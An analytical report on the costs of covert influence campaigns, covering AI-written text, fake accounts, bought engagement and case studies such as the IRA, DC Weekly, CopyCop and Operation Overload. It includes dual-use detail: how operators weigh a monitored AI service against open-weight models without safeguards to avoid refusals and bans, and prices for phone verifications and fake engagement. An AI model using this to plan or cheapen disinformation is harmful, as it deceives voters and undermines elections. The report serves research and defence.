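# The cost of influence campaigns: AI-written text, bought reach and manufactured consensus

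## What an influence campaign has to pay for

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments run these operations, public relations firms sell them, and social media lets private individuals run small ones. Every operation needs messages and a way to get them in front of people, and most also try to make the messages look widely shared. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the messages very cheap to produce. How much that lowers the cost of changing someone's mind depends on what the rest of the operation costs.

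Suppose a foreign ministry wants voters in a neighbouring country to reject a trade treaty, and it secretly pays ten people to run 100 social media accounts in the names of invented local farmers. This is an influence operation, and passing the 100 farmers off as a grassroots movement is astroturfing. If readers come to believe that farmers in general oppose the treaty, the ministry has also created a manufactured consensus, a false appearance that many independent people hold a view. Real cases are similar. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes an operator who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, among them workers, students, mothers and investors.

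The phrase "manufactured consensus" goes back to the propaganda researcher Samuel Woolley. In *Computational propaganda in the United States of America: Manufacturing consensus online*, Woolley and Guilbeault (2017) studied how automated accounts, or bots, supported American presidential candidates. Woolley's book *Manufacturing Consensus* followed in 2023. Park (2026), in the review *Samuel Woolley, Manufacturing Consensus*, traces the book's title to Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), a study of how elite-controlled mass media engineer public approval from above. Woolley examines how bots and fake profiles create an illusion of popularity. They inflate likes and follower counts, which pushes a topic into a platform's trending list, and journalists then report the trend as public feeling. Park complains that Woolley declines to count bots, which makes it hard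 to judge how large these campaigns are compared with real political movements. Budgets offer one way to estimate their size.

### Covert, open, state-run and hired

An influence operation differs from ordinary political advertising because it hides who is behind it, even if the message is identical. American law requires agents of foreign entities to register before they engage in political activity, and certain people who spend independently on federal elections to report that spending, as FBI agent David Holt explained in *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (2018). An advertiser who complies can buy ads under its own name and keep the same account for years, while a covert campaign has to pay for false identities and for new ones when a platform removes them.

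Some influence networks publish both openly and through undeclared accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Rybar, a Russian network that publishes under its own brand. ChatGPT users linked to Rybar also supplied posts to accounts with no declared connection to it.

The same report describes a hired campaign and a state campaign. In the first, accounts in several countries generated comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI connected the Pakistani part to a for-hire actor, whose instructions required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. In the state campaign, status reports from a user associated with Chinese law enforcement suggested that it had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A state pays its own staff even when they post nothing, whereas a client can hire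 a firm for a single campaign.

Nobody knows how big the disinformation-for-hire industry is. Jacob Wallis, in a chapter of Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022), cites an Oxford Internet Institute figure of $60 million spent since 2009, but that can include only the spending researchers found.

### The budget as a sum

A campaign's cost is the sum of five items:

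total cost = text and images + accounts + distribution + replacement + staff

| Item | What the money buys | The treaty campaign (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images | Writing, translation, graphics, including the writers' wages | $20,000 |
| Accounts | Fake personas, pages and websites | $10,000 |
| Distribution | Advertising, and payments to people who carry the message | $20,000 |
| Replacement | New accounts after a platform removes old ones | $10,000 |
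| Staff | Managers, analysts, technicians, office costs | $40,000 |
| Total | | $100,000 |

Some of these costs are fixed, such as the managers' pay, which costs the ministry the same however many posts the farmers publish. Marginal cost is the cost of one more post. If the $20,000 for text buys 20,000 posts, one more post costs $1, while the average post costs $5 once all other spending is included. If a language model writes each post for one cent, the text bill drops 99%, from $20,000 to $200, and the average cost of a post drops from $5 to $4.01.

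In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) points out that using a model can bring a fixed cost, because somebody has to train or adapt it, or at least teach the staff to use it. If the ministry spends $990 on that and saves 99 cents a post, it breaks even after 1,000 posts. Musser also warns that writing is only part of the work, and that for some operations it may cost less than maintaining fake accounts or finding the right channels.

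### Reach, and the price of a changed mind

Paid reach is the views a campaign buys from a platform as advertising. Advertisers usually state the price as CPM, the cost of showing an advertisement one thousand times. At a CPM of $10, the ministry's $20,000 buys two million showings. If the average person sees the advertisement five times, it reaches 400,000 people at five cents each. Some reports instead calculate CPM per thousand accounts reached, which gives the same purchase a CPM of $50. The click-through rate is the share of people shown an advertisement who click its link. At 1%, 4,000 people click, and each click costs $5.

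Unpaid reach comes from followers or from a platform's recommendation algorithm, which ranks the posts each user sees. Suppose the farmers' posts reach another 70,000 people this way. Earned reach comes from a trusted source that carries the message. If a newspaper column repeats the farmers' complaints to 30,000 more people, the campaign has now reached 500,000, assuming no overlap. Reaching the last 100,000 added nothing to the advertising bill, but writing the posts and building the accounts still had a cost.

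Good text does not guarantee a large audience without paid promotion. In the Rybar case, OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. Its investigators thought the difference was more likely due to the popularity of the accounts that posted them than to the text.

Views are still only views. The measure of value for money is

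cost per opinion changed = cost per person reached ÷ share of those reached who change their minds

The ministry has spent $100,000 to reach 500,000 people, or 20 cents each. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, so researchers compare those who saw a message with a control group who did not. The average difference between the groups is the persuasion effect. If 50% of the control group oppose the treaty and 51% of the people reached do, the effect is one percentage point, and the campaign has gained a net 5,000 opinions at $20 each. If the effect were a tenth of a point, each opinion would cost $200. If the text were free, the budget would fall to $80,000, and the cost per opinion at a one-point effect would fall from $20 to $16.

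So the answer is far more sensitive to persuasion and reach than to the cost of writing, at least with numbers like these. The formula also treats an opinion that lasts a week the same as one that lasts until polling day, and it leaves out campaigns with goals other than changing opinions. Woolley argues, in Park's summary, that propagandists often aim for apathy or general discontent.

### The Internet Research Agency

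The most detailed public records of a campaign run entirely by people concern the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a private company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online before and after the 2016 presidential election. The businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin financed it through his Concord companies. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the Russian government had tasked and supported the IRA's interference in the election.

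Much of the detail comes from prosecutors. In the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), a grand jury alleged that the company employed hundreds of people. It alleged that by July 2016 more than eighty of them worked in the department that addressed Americans, the "translator project", in day and night shifts to suit American time zones. Special counsel Robert Mueller, in a report for the Justice Department, counted eighteen departments at the company in 2014, up from seven the year before. Writing posts was one of many jobs, and the departments included finance, graphics, analytics and search engine optimisation. In its press release, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, the Justice Department noted that the charges were unproven. Prosecutors did not allege that the scheme had altered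 the election's outcome.

The often-repeated figure of $1.25 million a month comes from a budget that the IRA submitted to Concord around September 2016. It covered all of Project Lakhta, which also targeted audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union. Holt, citing the records of the project's chief accountant, put actual spending at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017, or about $1 million a month. Proposed budgets later rose above $1.9 million for June 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, only a portion of the money went on operations against the United States. Even so, Project Lakhta spent in one year a fifth of what the Oxford researchers had found for the entire influence-for-hire trade over more than a decade.

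The accountant's entries fit the five-part sum fairly well. She recorded "developing accounts" on Twitter, advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and the Russian network VKontakte, payments for bloggers and activists, domain names, software, office rent and garbage disposal. Holt's account doesn't list replacement separately, so its cost is probably included in the other entries.

Advertising made up a tiny share of the spending. Facebook told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the IRA spent about $100,000 on advertisements over two years, less than half of one percent of what Project Lakhta spent in 2016 and 2017. For the first half of 2018, Holt found a little over $66,000 for Facebook and Instagram advertisements in a proposed budget of more than $10 million. The committee compared nearly 3,400 advertisements with 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million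 tweets, and concluded that paid advertising was not key to the operation.

That conclusion is right about the money, but some of the unpaid reach began as paid reach. Lawfare's *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence Operations* notes that the IRA bought advertisements partly to promote its own pages. The IRA's most popular Facebook group ended with more than 300,000 followers.

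Facebook's general counsel estimated that the IRA's posts went directly into the news feeds of 29 million people, and that as many as 126 million may have received at least one once sharing and liking are included. For those audiences, $24 million comes to between 19 and 83 cents per person. Both figures are rough because the spending covers other countries too and leaves out 2015, when Facebook's count of posts begins, and because a post that reaches a feed may go unread. None of these documents includes the other half of the formula, the share of people who changed their minds.

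### The Breakout Scale

When investigators don't have that share, they usually grade how far an operation spread. They commonly use the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020 and explains in a chapter of Smith and colleagues' collection. The grade depends on how many platforms an operation uses and how many communities see its content. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news.

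| Category | What puts an operation there | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that only repost each other |
| 2 | Several platforms without spread, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
| 3 | Several platforms, with several communities sharing on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, in late 2020 |
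| 4 | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | The *Los Angeles Times* embedding two IRA tweets in a 2017 article |
| 5 | Celebrities or leading politicians amplify it | UK opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| 6 | It changes policy or events, or credibly threatens to | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation had staged |

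A long campaign can move up and down the scale. Secondary Infektion was in category 2 for nearly all of its run and reached category 5 once, weeks before a British general election. Many operations never leave the bottom of the scale. OpenAI put a recent cluster it called "Tech and Tariffs" in category 1 and found no meaningful breakout by a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres.

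Nimmo designed the scale to compare potential impact while an investigation is still running, and a high category does not mean a large audience. OpenAI placed the Argentine campaign at the low end of category 4 because regional news sites had apparently run some of its articles, although its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. Another operation was rated category 3 in 2024, largely for its apparent "information partnerships", but it had an X account with 172 followers the following August, according to OpenAI (2025).

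The scale can also underrate an operation. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but works poorly for those that build relationships inside a community. Its main example is a service that used fake personas to promote clients' political narratives. The AI company Anthropic exposed the service in April 2025. Such an operation could stay in a low category and still persuade the few people it targeted.

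### Only the operations that someone caught

Most public knowledge of these campaigns starts with a takedown, in which a platform or an AI company removes a network of accounts and often publishes a report. Wanless (2020) observed in *On Disinformation* that understanding of influence operations relies largely on data from social media companies, and that the impact of these operations is hard to evaluate precisely. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also relied on the companies to identify Russian activity, and conceded that the companies, the government and the committee itself did not know its full scope.

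Companies can report only the operations they catch, and these may not be typical. If they mostly catch careless ones, their reports will make influence operations look clumsier and less effective than they are. Large networks may also be easier to detect, which would make the typical operation look bigger and more expensive than it is. Nobody can check how far the reports are off, because there is no list of the operations that went undetected.

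The companies also see only part of what they catch. OpenAI could read what the Chinese user typed into ChatGPT, including status reports on the operations, and it found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the reports described. But people who write status reports for their superiors have reason to exaggerate, and a company that can read an operator's drafts may not be able to see the audience. A social media platform can count views but seldom knows what anyone paid for them. Court documents on the IRA are unusual because investigators obtained the accountant's books.

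## What the text costs

Before language models, an operator had to pay somebody to write each post. Musser's cost model starts with the writer's wage. If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w/L*.

Musser took both numbers from press reports on Russian troll farms, offices whose staff post under false names. *BuzzFeed News* found IRA job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 offering 40,000 roubles a month, or between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour, depending on the length of the working week and the exchange rate, which collapsed in late 2014. IRA employees who ran Twitter accounts had to write five or six tweets an hour. In 2022 a reporter for the St Petersburg publication *Fontanka* interviewed for a job at Cyber Front Z, an outfit apparently linked to the IRA. The job paid $1.41 to $2.78 an hour for 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour.

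The cost per post ranges from 6 cents, at the lowest wage and highest output, to $1.91, at the highest wage and lowest output. Musser picks the wage and output independently at random, with every value in each range equally likely, and gets a mean of 44 cents a post.

According to the reported figures, a comment from Cyber Front Z cost between 6 and 14 cents, while a tweet from the IRA cost at least 46 cents, so the mean doesn't describe either office very well. An operator who only wants short comments under other people's posts can therefore save much less money with AI than one whose writers have to maintain whole accounts.

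### AI drafts and a human reviewer

Musser expected most operators to use AI with a person in charge of quality. The model drafts a post, and a worker approves it, perhaps after a light edit, or throws it away. This is cheaper than human writing when

(w/(aL) + IC) / p < w/L

Three of the symbols are new:

- *a* is how many times faster a worker can prompt the model and check a draft than write a post from scratch.
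- *IC* is the inference cost, the price of running the model to produce one draft.
- *p* is the share of drafts that the operator can use.

A worker who writes *L* posts an hour can check *aL* drafts an hour, so at an hourly wage of *w*, each check costs *w*/(*aL*). Adding *IC*, the cost of generating a draft, gives the cost of one checked draft. Dividing that by *p*, the share of drafts that are usable, gives the cost per usable draft, including the cost of the rejected ones.

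Take the mean human price of 44 cents, and suppose that checking is five times as fast as writing and that three drafts in four are usable. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Musser assumed 40 tokens for a post. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.00006 a token for GPT-4, then its most powerful model, so a draft cost $0.0024. The price of a usable post is

(0.44/5 + 0.0024) / 0.75 = 0.0904 / 0.75 ≈ $0.12

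which is 73% less than 44 cents.

Nearly all of the 12 cents is the reviewer's wage. Without the inference cost, the inequality simplifies to p > 1/a, so at a checking speed (*a*) of five, the operator breaks even when one draft in five is usable. Musser let *a* vary between 2 and 10 and found an average break-even point of about 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%, so even a fairly unreliable model would have saved money. At 75% usable drafts, the average saving over ten million posts was more than $3 million, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimated from data Twitter released that accounts tied to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted more than that number, about 17 million inauthentic tweets, by the end of 2021.

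The least certain input is *a*. Its range comes from studies of programmers who used AI to complete code, and nobody seems to have timed propagandists using AI to write. The break-even point depends more on *a* than on wages, output or token prices.

### Token prices since 2023

The result barely depends on the 2023 token prices, which are out of date in late 2026. If the other assumptions hold, the post in the example would cost 11.7 cents even if tokens were free, because somebody still has to read the drafts.

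| How the operator makes a post | Cost per post | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | 44 cents | |
| AI drafts, a person reviews, 2023 token price | 12.1 cents | 73% |
| The same, with free tokens | 11.7 cents | 73% |
| Free tokens, and every draft is usable | 8.8 cents | 80% |
| Free tokens, every draft usable, checking ten times as fast as writing | 4.4 cents | 90% |
| Nobody reviews and every draft goes out, 2023 token price | 0.24 cents | over 99% |

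Better models help more than cheaper ones because they raise *p*, the share of outputs that are usable. That share may have been high from the start. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda articles, 16 of which argued the intended point. The 2025 paper *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

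The cost of running a model on one's own hardware also has a rough upper limit. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) had seven small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker monitoring their use, rewrite about 5,000 French news articles. Each model rewrote every article seven times, which took an average of 95.5 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), or about 370 rewrites an hour. At an assumed GPU rental price of $2 an hour, rewriting a whole article costs about half a cent.

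So the remaining saving is the reviewer's wage. In the worked case, ten million posts cost $1.2 million with review and $24,000 without it.

### A fake news site switches to AI

The best evidence of how AI helps a real operator comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. The site's operators switched to AI almost overnight, so *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could compare the site before and after the change.

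Until 20 September 2023 they copied stories word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. From that day they used new wording, though the facts, quotations and pictures still often matched a story another outlet had published the same day. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

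Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months before. The researchers used those months as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and including the slowdown would have exaggerated the increase. They couldn't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the number of staff.

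They also had no information on what the site cost to run, and the switch is a poor test of Musser's savings because Musser compares AI with paid writers, whereas DC Weekly had been copying its articles, which costs next to nothing. Unlike copying, AI let the operators take a story from Fox News or Russian state media, translate it if necessary and add a slant. Some articles accidentally included notes from the model that mention instructions to favour Republicans and to treat NATO and American support for Ukraine with cynicism. The model also scored stories for importance, which presumably helped the operators choose what to publish.

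To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates what share of an article belongs to each of 28 topics. If the shares are q₁ to q₂₈, their entropy is

H = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

which is zero for an article on a single topic and grows as an article mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The researchers read this as a broader site, but they calculated entropy article by article, so strictly it shows that individual articles mixed more topics. A site with 28 articles on 28 different topics would score zero. The longer list of sources is better evidence of breadth. The subject matter shifted as well, towards guns, crime and international news. The Hamas attack on Israel came 17 days after the switch and explains part of that, but guns and crime still gained ground once the researchers controlled for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

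In a survey experiment, 880 American adults took part in a test of 20 of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Readers rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Those who read articles from either period agreed with the claims more than people who hadn't read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and credibility ratings were practically the same. With only ten articles from each period, the experiment could easily have missed a small decline, but its results make a collapse in quality unlikely, even though the site had more than doubled its output.

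Most of these articles served to make DC Weekly look like a working newsroom. The operators placed more than a dozen invented stories among them, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. For a site like this, paying for the cheap text is more like paying for an account than paying for a message.

### Does anyone need to read the drafts?

Musser thought in 2023 that full automation would suit few campaigns, mainly those meant to distract people, where the quality of each post doesn't matter. Operators have since automated more than Musser expected.

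CopyCop is a Russian network that researchers have linked to sites built like DC Weekly. Icard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles published on 84 of its websites between December 2024 and December 2025, and searched them for leftover text from the language model's instructions or its replies to the operator. They found some on 50 of the 84 sites. One published article still contained the model's ten-point checklist of completed tasks, which included condemning President Macron, praising Vladimir Putin and removing all mention of other media. Probably no editor had read that article to the end, since an editor would have deleted the checklist.

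The researchers flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the collection. This is an estimate because another AI model did the searching and nobody checked its work against human judgment. The 9% covers only articles with visible slips, but if nobody read those, probably nobody read many of the others. In that case, the network was paying close to the amount in the bottom row of the table, with *p* at 100% because the operators had stopped rejecting anything.

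Instructions to the AI that leaked into published articles helped Wack and colleagues date DC Weekly's switch to AI, and gave Icard and colleagues direct evidence of how CopyCop's articles were made. All 84 websites have since shut down. It is unknown whether the leaks contributed, but an operator who saves 12 cents a post on reviewing and loses a website sooner also has to pay for a replacement sooner.

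An operator could also have a second model review the text. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested this on ordinary computers with four small models, at least three of them open-weight. The models wrote 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political personas, from far left to far right, and an open-weight model graded how well each reply fitted its persona. Olejnik concludes that small groups, as well as states, could fully automate production. The experiment shows that the whole process can run without people, but the grades are harder to trust because no human rated any of the replies and the grader was a version of one of the four models that wrote them.

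At the largest scale, people could never have reviewed all the text. In leaked files reported on by the investigative outlet VSquare, the Social Design Agency, a Russian propaganda contractor, claimed 33.9 million comments for the first four months of 2024. Its records list eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". At Cyber Front Z's quota of 200 comments a shift, eight people would have written about 136,000 comments in those months, 0.4% of the total. The agency may well have inflated its figure, but if it is anywhere near right, software posted almost all of the comments and people read hardly any of them first. The files also set quotas that seem meant for people, for one project aimed at Germany and France: 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles.

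Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a review of several well-known operations including CopyCop, found that AI had increased their speed and scale while the quality of the content stayed low. One would expect this result if the operators used AI to save on wages and did not edit the output.

### Operation Overload

Text is the cheapest thing an AI model makes, but some operators have used AI mainly for pictures and video. Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, is a pro-Russian campaign that has impersonated news organisations since 2023. Its operators email journalists and fact-checkers, asking them to investigate the campaign's own fakes, and hope they will publish the fakes, even if only to debunk them.

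In 2025 the Finnish company CheckFirst and the London nonprofit Reset Tech reported a surge in the output of a pro-Russia disinformation campaign. They found 230 separate pieces of content from July 2023 to June 2024, and 587 in the eight months from September 2024, according to Gilbert's *WIRED* article *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The monthly rate rose from about 19 to about 73. Videos made up 367 of the 587, and most of those used AI, for instance to clone a person's voice. One video altered footage about a social science prize so that a French university lecturer appeared to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party AfD.

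The researchers attributed the surge to free, publicly available AI tools and found no sign of custom software. The tools let the operators turn one false story into a video, several images and a fake web page. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. No one outside the campaign knows its budget or staff size, and researchers may also find more of a campaign's output the longer they follow it. Still, quadrupling video output with actors and editors would have been expensive, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted more than 80 impersonated organisations in the first three months of 2025.

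The emails show how little the price of writing can matter. Gilbert reports that up to 170,000 went to more than 240 recipients, and notes that AI did not write the text. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts just over 700 emails. The two figures agree if each email went to everyone on the list, since 700 times 240 is 168,000. In that case, somebody had to write about 700 short messages in eight months, or roughly three a day. Even at $1.91 each, the highest price in Musser's range, writing them would have cost about $1,300.

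The campaign is still running. Meyer's *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (2026), an analysis for the German research centre CeMAS, reports that it has been targeting Germany's autumn 2026 elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, Berlin and Lower Saxony. The title of ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) suggests that the campaign has adopted no new methods.

### What a ban costs

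An operator who uses a model over the internet faces a cost that the table leaves out. The company that runs the model can monitor what its users ask for and close their accounts. Musser adds this to the formula with two more symbols. *λ* is the chance that any one draft leads to detection, and *P* is the penalty each time, so monitoring adds *Pλ* to the cost of a draft:

cost per usable post = (w/(aL) + IC + Pλ) / p

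Musser assumes that a banned operator needs between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time to resume, at an average cost of $6.84. In the worked example, a 0.1% chance of detection per draft adds about 1 cent to the 12-cent post. A 1% chance adds 9 cents, and the post still costs less than half as much as a human-written one. At about 3.5%, the model is no longer cheaper than a human writer. Across the whole range of assumptions, Musser found that a 10% chance per draft removes nearly all incentive to use the model.

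That is a demanding standard. At 10%, an operator would get an average of ten drafts from each account before losing it. The standard also assumes that hiring writers is the only alternative.

If the operator can instead download an open-weight model that produces usable drafts 90% as often, *p* in the worked case falls from 75% to 67.5%, and the cost of a post rises from 12.1 to 13.4 cents. Once monitoring adds more than that 1.3 cents per post, the operator switches to the open-weight model, and stricter monitoring adds no further cost. Over ten million posts, monitoring can add at most about $134,000. Musser's estimate of this maximum, for models that produce usable drafts more than half the time, is under $250,000. Both figures are small compared with a saving of $3 million.

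Downloading and adapting a model has a fixed cost, so the monitored service is cheaper for small campaigns. Musser estimates that the adapted model becomes cheaper at roughly 130,000 posts, assuming that adapting an open-weight model costs $600 and that the monitored service performs equally well and detects one draft in a thousand. Training a new model is hardly ever worth the cost. At $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, an operator would need to produce about 410 million posts before the new model became cheaper than the adapted one. China's government may fabricate about that many comments a year, according to an estimate Musser cites, but scattered officials seem to write them, and no single office would recover the expense.

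Operators' behavior since then fits the model fairly well, at least for the big networks. DC Weekly used an OpenAI model in 2023. By September 2025, CopyCop was running its own copies of Llama 3, an open-weight family from Meta, to fill more than 300 fake news sites, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025). The research team Insikt Group made the attribution and believed that the network used versions without the usual safeguards. Such versions also avoid refusals, which would otherwise lower *p*.

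Icard and colleagues tested whether CopyCop used the three Llama models it was suspected of using. Their method relies on the fact that language models asked to rewrite a text tend to change it less if it was written by AI. All three Llama models changed CopyCop's articles less than articles from the French press, but so did two Mistral models, one of them by the widest margin of all. The test supports the claim that CopyCop used small open-weight models but doesn't establish which ones.

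Many other operators still use the monitored services, although Olejnik reasons that a covert operation cannot safely depend on a company that might expose it. OpenAI, which does not allow access from Russia, banned a group of very likely Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to write social media comments promoting a supposed research institute. Many of the articles on the institute's website were copies of real academic work rather than ChatGPT output, which shows that copying still competes with AI on price.

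Bans do not always end an operation, either. OpenAI first reported on the Russian campaign "Stop News" in October 2024. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how the company banned it again a year later. By then the operators were also trying other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* added two more cases in October 2026.

The $6.84 penalty is probably too low for cases like these, because it covers only a worker's time. AI companies also publish what they find, and a report can expose websites and personas that took months to build. If exposure cost an operation $1,000 (an invented figure), a one-in-a-thousand chance of detection would add $1 to every draft, and writing by hand would be cheaper. An operator with a good open-weight model can avoid that expense for about a cent a post. A ban can still destroy whatever the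 operator had already built when the company noticed, mostly accounts.

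## What fake accounts and fake engagement cost

The ministry in the invented treaty campaign needs 100 accounts because it wants readers to see 100 farmers, and a single account would look like one person no matter how much it posted. The ministry may also want accounts that like and share the farmers' posts, which can affect how widely a platform shows them. It also needs spare accounts to replace those the platform removes.

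A new account has almost no audience. In one batch of Rybar tweets that OpenAI traced, views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, on an account with over 600,000 followers. The market prices below are for accounts without a large following.

### The market in phone verifications

Before opening an account, a platform usually texts a code to a phone number and asks the user to enter it. Most people have only one or two numbers, so this check ought to make a thousand accounts much harder to open than one.

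A resale market for verification codes weakens the phone-number check. Sellers run "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards, the chips that give a phone its number. A customer pays for a single code, and the seller can reuse the number on another platform. Anton Dek, who co-led a University of Cambridge study of the market, says one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card on popular apps and profit from the rest.

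In October 2025 police seized about 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards from a network linked to more than 49 million fake accounts, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*. That is about 1,200 accounts per card, though the network may have used other cards earlier. At an invented price of $5 per card, the card cost per account would be about 0.4 cents. CyberScoop reports that the service supplied phone numbers to people in more than 80 countries. The known harm was fraud, with over 3,000 victims according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025). Political campaigns can buy from the same kind of supplier, so scammers help pay for the equipment those campaigns use.

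*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. The index records the daily price of a verification for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, along with how many verifications each seller has in stock. The researchers identified 17 sellers and chose the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of these at a time, with the others in reserve.

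The averages below cover the year to July 2025. They come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* and, for Turkey, Malta and Germany, from The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?*

| Country of the number | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
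| Turkey | $2.54 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| Malta | $2.18 | TikTok | $0.11 |
| Germany | $0.63 | LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United States | $0.26 | X | $0.10 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Facebook | $0.08 |

Prices within a country also vary widely by platform, which the averages don't show. An American phone number costs about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, suggested to Reuters that messaging apps may vet new accounts more strictly. WhatsApp said it also screens users by technical and behavioural signals, so having a phone number doesn't guarantee that an account will last.

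When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, because platforms block many of the cheapest ones. If a seller charges for failures, the cost of a working account is the price divided by the success rate. At the average American price of 26 cents, a working account costs $1.24 with the first seller and at most 29 cents with the second.

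For the treaty campaign, 100 verifications at 10 cents each would cost $10 of its $10,000 account budget. Most of the rest would go toward making the farmers believable. A government may not pay even the $10. Dek thinks state operations often use their own infrastructure, which the index cannot track.

### Prices before an election

Dek and colleagues also looked for political demand by comparing prices on eight major platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections between summer 2024 and summer 2025. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no such rise for Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, LinkedIn or Google's services.

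Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers. A supposed local with a foreign number looks suspicious, so an operator has to buy numbers in the country where the election takes place. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered. Facebook and the other platforms also have greater reach, which keeps demand for their accounts high all year.

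The pattern fits this explanation well. If prices had risen on two of the eight platforms at random, the chance of it being this pair would be 1 in 28. But both are messaging apps with expensive accounts, and stricter vetting before a vote would raise their prices without extra demand. The buyers could also be domestic parties or scammers.

Whatever the cause, the price rise is too small to deter anyone, but it is useful as a warning to investigators. It adds about 11 cents to the price of a Telegram account and 15 cents to that of a WhatsApp account, or $150 for a thousand WhatsApp accounts.

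### Buying likes, views and comments

Many buyers want only fake engagement, which sellers supply from accounts they already control. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has tested this market since 2019. Its researchers publish harmless, non-political posts, buy fake engagement for them and track how much of it the platforms remove.

The table covers four of its six experiments. The first row comes from NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*, the second from Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023), *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, and the third from Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024), *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. The fourth and newest comes from Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), the next edition of *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*.

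| Year | Spent | Comments | Likes | Views | Other | Average price per item | Online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €300 | 3,530 | 25,750 | 20,000 | 5,100 followers | 0.55 cents | about 80% |
| 2022 | €168 | 1,225 | 6,560 | 15,785 | 3,739 shares | 0.62 cents | over 93% |
| 2024 | €58 | 1,150 | 11,725 | 8,233 | 3,150 shares | 0.24 cents | 86% |
| 2025 | €252 | 17,553 | 37,814 | 27,653 | 16,025 shares | 0.25 cents | about 72% |

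The last figure is a simple average across seven platforms. On X, 43% of the fake engagement survived, and on YouTube 56%, compared with 79% on Facebook, 84% on Instagram and all of it on Bluesky. For TikTok, the newest edition gives both 68% and 83%, and using the higher number would raise the average to 74%.

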